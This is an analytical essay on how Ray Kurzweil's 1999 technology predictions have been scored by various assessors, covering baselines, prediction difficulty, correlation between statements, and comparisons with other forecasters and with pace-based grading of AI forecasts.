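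Nobody seems to have had a new group assess all 105 statements since 2020. Luu graded 59 predictions from Wikipedia's list, which covers several target years, and counted four (7%) as correct, treating near misses as wrong. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* reviews the 2019 predictions one by one and is at least as harsh.

### Predictions about talking to machines

The predictions about language are the most likely to be judged differently now than in 2020. Luu graded Wikipedia's versions of them in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his opinion of the technology is out of date, though his reading of the wording is still useful.

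Kurzweil predicted that people would communicate with computers by speech and gesture instead of keyboards, mostly through assistants with personalities. Luu marked this wrong because "instead" implies that speech has replaced the keyboard. Conversational assistants have become far more capable since then, but someone who types a question to a chatbot is still using a keyboard. The prediction would be true only if people changed how they usually work.

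Kurzweil predicted that translation software would be much better and that people would routinely use it in conversation. Luu gave him a "yes" but considered the prediction almost meaningless, since translation software was obviously better in 2019 than in 1999. Luu paid less attention to the word "routinely", which is the harder part of the prediction to meet. Software can now translate an ordinary conversation well, but most people rarely need it to.

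Kurzweil made a weaker claim about companions, writing only that people were beginning to have deep relationships with automated personalities. Some people now form strong attachments to chatbots, so an assessor today would probably mark that prediction as true. The same assessor would have more trouble with his prediction that most business transactions involve a simulated person, because a purchase on an ordinary website doesn't involve one.

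## What the scores show about Kurzweil as a forecaster

In 2014 Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used the nine assessors' scores in a paper on how far to trust predictions about AI, with Kurzweil as one of five case studies. They thought many of his predictions were specific, and that some had failed for that reason, so they considered his score of 42% impressive. They took it as support for his main model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, and as a sign that he had some talent for guessing its effects on the world. But Kurzweil had given himself 86% or more, which suggested to them that he doesn't make good use of feedback. They concluded that people should probably pay more attention to his model than to his judgement.

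Armstrong and colleagues also relied on research about experts in general. In the studies they cite, the quality of an expert's judgement depends mostly on the kind of task, and it drops sharply when feedback is late or missing. Someone who forecasts ten years ahead gets very little feedback. Experts in that position often do better if they design a simple model and use its predictions. Armstrong and colleagues also repeat a 2012 finding by Armstrong and Sotala that experts and non-experts make similar predictions about when AI will arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column, but the error doesn't affect the scoring of Kurzweil.

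The model Armstrong and colleagues endorse is only part of the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil offered the law as a causal explanation of biological evolution and the whole history of technology, including computing. They tested this causal claim by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, or a worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. If the law fixed the pace of events, such accidents could not have changed it, and most of what scientists and historians believe about them would be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who agreed with the law, and called it a "literary device".

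The law did much better as a description of computing alone. They found it hard to imagine the last fifty years of a technological civilisation without exponential growth in computing, except perhaps in one without a free market. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on a few lucky events, though it doesn't show how long the trend will last. They also say that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has survived changes of substrate "from transistors to GPUs", which is an odd example because GPUs, or graphics processors, are made of transistors.

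### How hard the predictions were

Most of the argument depends on whether 42% is impressive, which can't be judged from the percentage alone. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions. His record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but it doesn't show that he is more far-sighted than someone who got half of a list of bold predictions right.

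Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 mixes bold predictions with safe ones. His prediction that intelligent roads would be in use was ambitious, and his prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional was almost certain to come true, but both count equally in the score. If informed people in 1999 had given the first a 10% chance and the second 97%, they would have expected 0.10 + 0.97 = 1.07 of the two to come true. One did, so Kurzweil's 50% on this pair is slightly below the 53.5% those chances imply.

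The same comparison would work for the whole chapter. If pᵢ is the chance that informed people in 1999 would have given statement i, the useful number is

hits − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₇₂).

Whether Kurzweil's score of 42%, or about 72 hits, is good depends on how likely his predictions seemed in 1999, and nobody collected those estimates at the time. If people had given the predictions an average chance of 20%, they would have expected about 34 hits, and 72 would be a very good result, but if the average had been 50%, they would have expected 86, and 72 would be a bad one.

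Armstrong and colleagues relied instead on a "subjective overview" of the predictions. One of their examples of a specific prediction was that people would harvest spare computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. But they judged the successes and failures together, and failed bold predictions don't make successful safe ones more impressive. Dan Luu illustrated this with an imaginary forecaster who gets seven of 40 boring predictions right and none of 22 wild ones. Luu thought Kurzweil's successes tended to be boring too, such as predicting that there would be no global economic collapse.

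One of the nine assessors raised a similar worry in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*. The assessor listed several statements that had come true but seemed obvious, including "China has also emerged as a powerful economic player", and thought that comparing Kurzweil's predictive power with other people's would misuse the data. The assessor also admitted that the statements might seem obvious only in hindsight.

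Armstrong answers such complaints by saying that hindsight makes hard predictions look easy. Many revolutionary ideas seem unoriginal once everyone has accepted them, and it means little that other people had the same idea without evidence of how widely it was believed. Such evidence is hard to get, as two readers found when they argued over China. One pointed out that in 1999 China already had the world's seventh-largest economy and the fastest growth of the seven. The other replied that it could have stagnated, as Japan had, and that very high growth rates usually fall. When the first reader proposed redoing the forecast with data available in 1999, the other objected that many sources had vanished from the web, and that people who had been wrong about China would no longer be citing what they wrote.

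Armstrong is right about hindsight, but if nobody can now tell how hard the predictions were, he has no firm basis for calling 42% impressive.

### The missing baseline

Armstrong wrote that even a success rate of 30% was much higher than chance. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, he replied that his comparison was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to allow a decent base rate.

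Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains when random guessing has a definite success rate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave forecasters questions with a fixed list of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing gets that question right a third of the time. Kurzweil's statements have no list of alternatives, so there is no such rate for them. Chance would also be too easy a standard, since anyone with ordinary knowledge of the world can beat random statements about it.

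Armstrong's readers suggested several other comparisons. One reader proposed reversing some of the statements, so that some assessors would score "technology X is ubiquitous" and others "technology X is not ubiquitous". If 45% called the original true and 70% called the reversed version true, the total of 115% would show that assessors were too ready to agree with what they read. The reader expected a total above 100%, as in experiments with horoscopes. This would be a good check on the assessors, but it wouldn't measure how hard the predictions were.

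Guesses made in advance would better measure how difficult the predictions were. One reader proposed asking non-experts which of a new set of Kurzweil's predictions they believed, then waiting ten years to see whether he had done better than they had. Another reader, who had bought *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right, offered to look for the copy. Even a full set of such notes would not measure all of Kurzweil's achievement, because judging an idea is easier than thinking of it. For example, he predicted networked computers in clothing and jewelry, which did not become common, but few people would have come up with the idea.

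A third possibility is to score a rival book from the same period. Luu did something like this in 2022, when he graded *Futurewise*, a 1998 book by the business speaker Patrick Dixon, and part of *Visions*, a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku. He gave Dixon 10%, Kurzweil 7% and Kaku 3%. Luu compiled the three lists of predictions in different ways, and Kurzweil's figure comes from only four successes, so the ranking means little. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt that Kurzweil was much more accurate than other futurists of the time.

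### Splitting and dependence

Scores also depend on how much text counts as one prediction. The strict reader who put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20% on Armstrong's ten paragraphs counted the one on the underclass as a failure because they thought only the first of its three sentences was true. Scoring each sentence separately would give one success out of three, and the reader expected Kurzweil's total to rise if all ten paragraphs were scored that way.

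A rough calculation shows how much scoring whole paragraphs, rather than single statements, can lower the result. Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs in the chapter and later cut it into 172 statements, or about 2.7 per paragraph. If each statement had a 42% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that everything in an average paragraph was true would be 0.42^2.7, or about 10%. Statements in the same paragraph tend to be true or false together, so the figure would be higher. A strict reader who arrived at 10 to 20% and the assessors who arrived at 42% could therefore be describing much the same record.

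Whether to score single claims or whole paragraphs depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone planning a business around one claim needs to know how often single claims come true, while someone who wants to know whether Kurzweil foresaw the world of 2009 has more reason to require the whole paragraph to be right.

Statements across the whole chapter can also depend on each other. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that a forecaster could turn Moore's law into one prediction or into many, about laptops, supercomputers and the programs that run on them. Someone could even make a separate prediction about computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, and get nearly all of the predictions right or nearly all wrong. Kurzweil's statements are less closely linked than that, but many share the same assumptions about hardware.

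Correlation between the statements leaves the 42% unchanged but makes it less informative about how Kurzweil would do on another set of predictions. With n statements and an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent statements is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). If r were only 0.05, the 172 statements would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The standard error of the score, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would rise from about 4 percentage points to about 12.

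### What the assessors may have got wrong

Kurzweil's best reply to the assessors might be that they didn't know the facts. A new product can exist for years before most people hear of it, so their ignorance would tend to lower his score. The strict reader of Armstrong's ten paragraphs didn't know that walking machines for paraplegic people existed and almost marked that prediction false, but changed the grade after seeing an article Armstrong had linked to.

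Ignorance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. To raise 43% to 86%, about three quarters of the false, weakly false or undecided assessments would have to be mistaken. One commenter suggested showing assessors Kurzweil's reasons for his own grades and counting how many changed their minds. This could separate mistakes about the facts from disagreements about wording.

Bias could have raised or lowered the scores, since technology enthusiasts might be generous to Kurzweil or tired of hearing about him. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them or, failing that, imagining that they came from someone like the Archbishop of Canterbury. This advice would have been just as useful for Kurzweil's predictions about schools and politics, but the assessors knew he had written them.

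### Whether Kurzweil ignored feedback

The gap between the two scores is large enough to remain despite most of these problems, but what it shows about Kurzweil is less clear. When Armstrong read Kurzweil's self-assessment in 2012, he noticed that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Armstrong thought Kurzweil might be twisting his predictions, might have been misled by hindsight, or might have meant something different from what he wrote, but he saw no way to tell which.

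The 2014 paper is too quick to infer from Kurzweil's generous self-assessment that he used feedback poorly. If he had always meant the weaker claims, he worded his predictions badly in 1999 but didn't ignore the evidence in 2010. He often accepted the facts, such as that most people were not dictating their text. He was also defending his reputation in public, and he may have learned more from his mistakes than he admitted.

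A better test is whether he changed his methods after predictions failed. The 2019 predictions can't show this, because he published them in the same book as those for 2009, before he had any feedback on either. Luu looked at Kurzweil's other work and found that he had used much the same method from 1990 onwards. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was predicting this for 2029. He had allowed slightly more time than before but kept the basic forecast. This is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the 86%, although it concerns only one topic.

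### Whether the record supports his model

Armstrong and colleagues credit the successful predictions largely to Kurzweil's model and treat his self-assessment as evidence against his judgement. But almost every prediction required both the model and his judgement. An exponential curve can suggest that speech recognition will improve, but Kurzweil had to decide for himself that people would then stop typing. A correct prediction might owe more to his judgement than to the curve, and some, such as the one about China, probably owe little to a model of computing.

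Muehlhauser describes this as a general problem with old forecasts, since very few studies show which factors made a forecaster accurate. A fairer test of the model would use only statements that follow almost directly from the trend. For example, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009. Luu, who judged nearly everything else harshly, called this technically true but thought counting raw operations was a silly way to measure a computer.

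Luu also criticised Kurzweil's model, which assumed that the rate of exponential growth would keep rising. According to Luu, engineers around 2000 widely expected the growth rate of processor performance to fall, because shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. A forecaster could therefore be right that chips would keep improving and still expect far too much from computers by 2019.

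The 24% score for 2019 weakens the claim that Kurzweil's record validates the model. If 42% for 2009 supports the model, a much lower score on predictions from the same book should count against it to some extent. Armstrong could reply that twenty-year predictions are harder, so 24% might be as impressive as 42%, but without a baseline, one could excuse almost any drop this way. The low score could also reflect Kurzweil's poor guesses about what people would do with computers, which would fit the paper's advice to trust the model more than the man. The overall percentages don't show whether the model or Kurzweil's judgement failed.

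### Why other scorings differ

Much of the difference between Luu's 7% and Armstrong's results comes from the material they used and how it was graded. The Wikipedia summaries that Luu graded often join several claims in one sentence. He rejected the prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books because only the book size was right. Armstrong's assessors could have given partial credit for such a list. Luu also sometimes considered whether a prediction fitted the future Kurzweil had in mind, as well as whether it was literally true.

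A scoring of three science fiction writers used a more lenient rule. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported on predictions that the consultancy Arb Research had collected from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky wanted to know whether reasonably thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and chose writers famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. He left out predictions that Arb had marked as ambiguous or near misses, and Luu objected that near misses should count as misses.

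Armstrong's totals allow a similar calculation for Kurzweil, which drops the undecided and both "weakly" grades and compares only "true" with "false".

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Share correct without near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 30 or more | about half |
| Clarke | 30 or more | about half |
| Heinlein | 30 or more | about 35% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 10 | 46% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 20 | 19% |

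On this measure, Kurzweil's ten-year predictions did about as well as Asimov's and Clarke's much longer ones, and his twenty-year predictions did worse than Heinlein's. This doesn't show that Heinlein was the better forecaster, because Karnofsky thought many of Heinlein's successes were obvious or hard to interpret, such as the prediction that nobody would travel through time.

Arb tried to address this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient statement with no trend behind it. Armstrong's assessors had no such scale. But Arb rated the predictions decades after they were made, so hindsight could have affected the ratings, and Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered the rating of one of Clarke's predictions to 3. Karnofsky called the writers' collective record "mediocre" but not hopeless, and placed Kurzweil's between "mediocre"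 and "fine".

Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, was less hopeful about learning from old forecasts. He looked for systematic evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, commissioned another, and found it difficult to learn much of value from any of them. Some forecasts were easy to check, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't define "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often had little reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which he made in 1999, are also vague and lack probabilities, and more careful scoring in 2013 could not fix that.

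### Measuring how late a prediction is

A true-or-false score gives the same result to a prediction that comes true three years late as to one that never does. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) kept this distinction by estimating how fast events were moving compared with their own detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

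OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that leading AI companies would reach valuations of $500 billion that June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. Progress that should have taken about two months took about six, roughly a third of the predicted pace. A strict true-or-false score for June would mark the prediction false, while a grace period of a few months would make it fully true.

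In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress on their quantitative predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update with data up to July raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how they group the predictions, because the February figure weights them by category. A plain average of the individual predictions from the same data would have been 75%, with a median of 84%. Like Kurzweil, they were judging their own predictions, but many of these were numerical, which left less room for generous readings.

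The method could be useful for some of Kurzweil's predictions. A prediction made in 1999 for 2009 that came true in 2011 took twelve years instead of ten, a pace of 83%. If it came true in 2019, the pace would be 50%. But someone would first have to decide when a vague statement became true, which would revive the arguments about "commonly" and "typically". Also, the prediction about intelligent roads may never come true because, as one of Armstrong's readers noted in 2012, cars were being developed that could drive themselves without help from the road.
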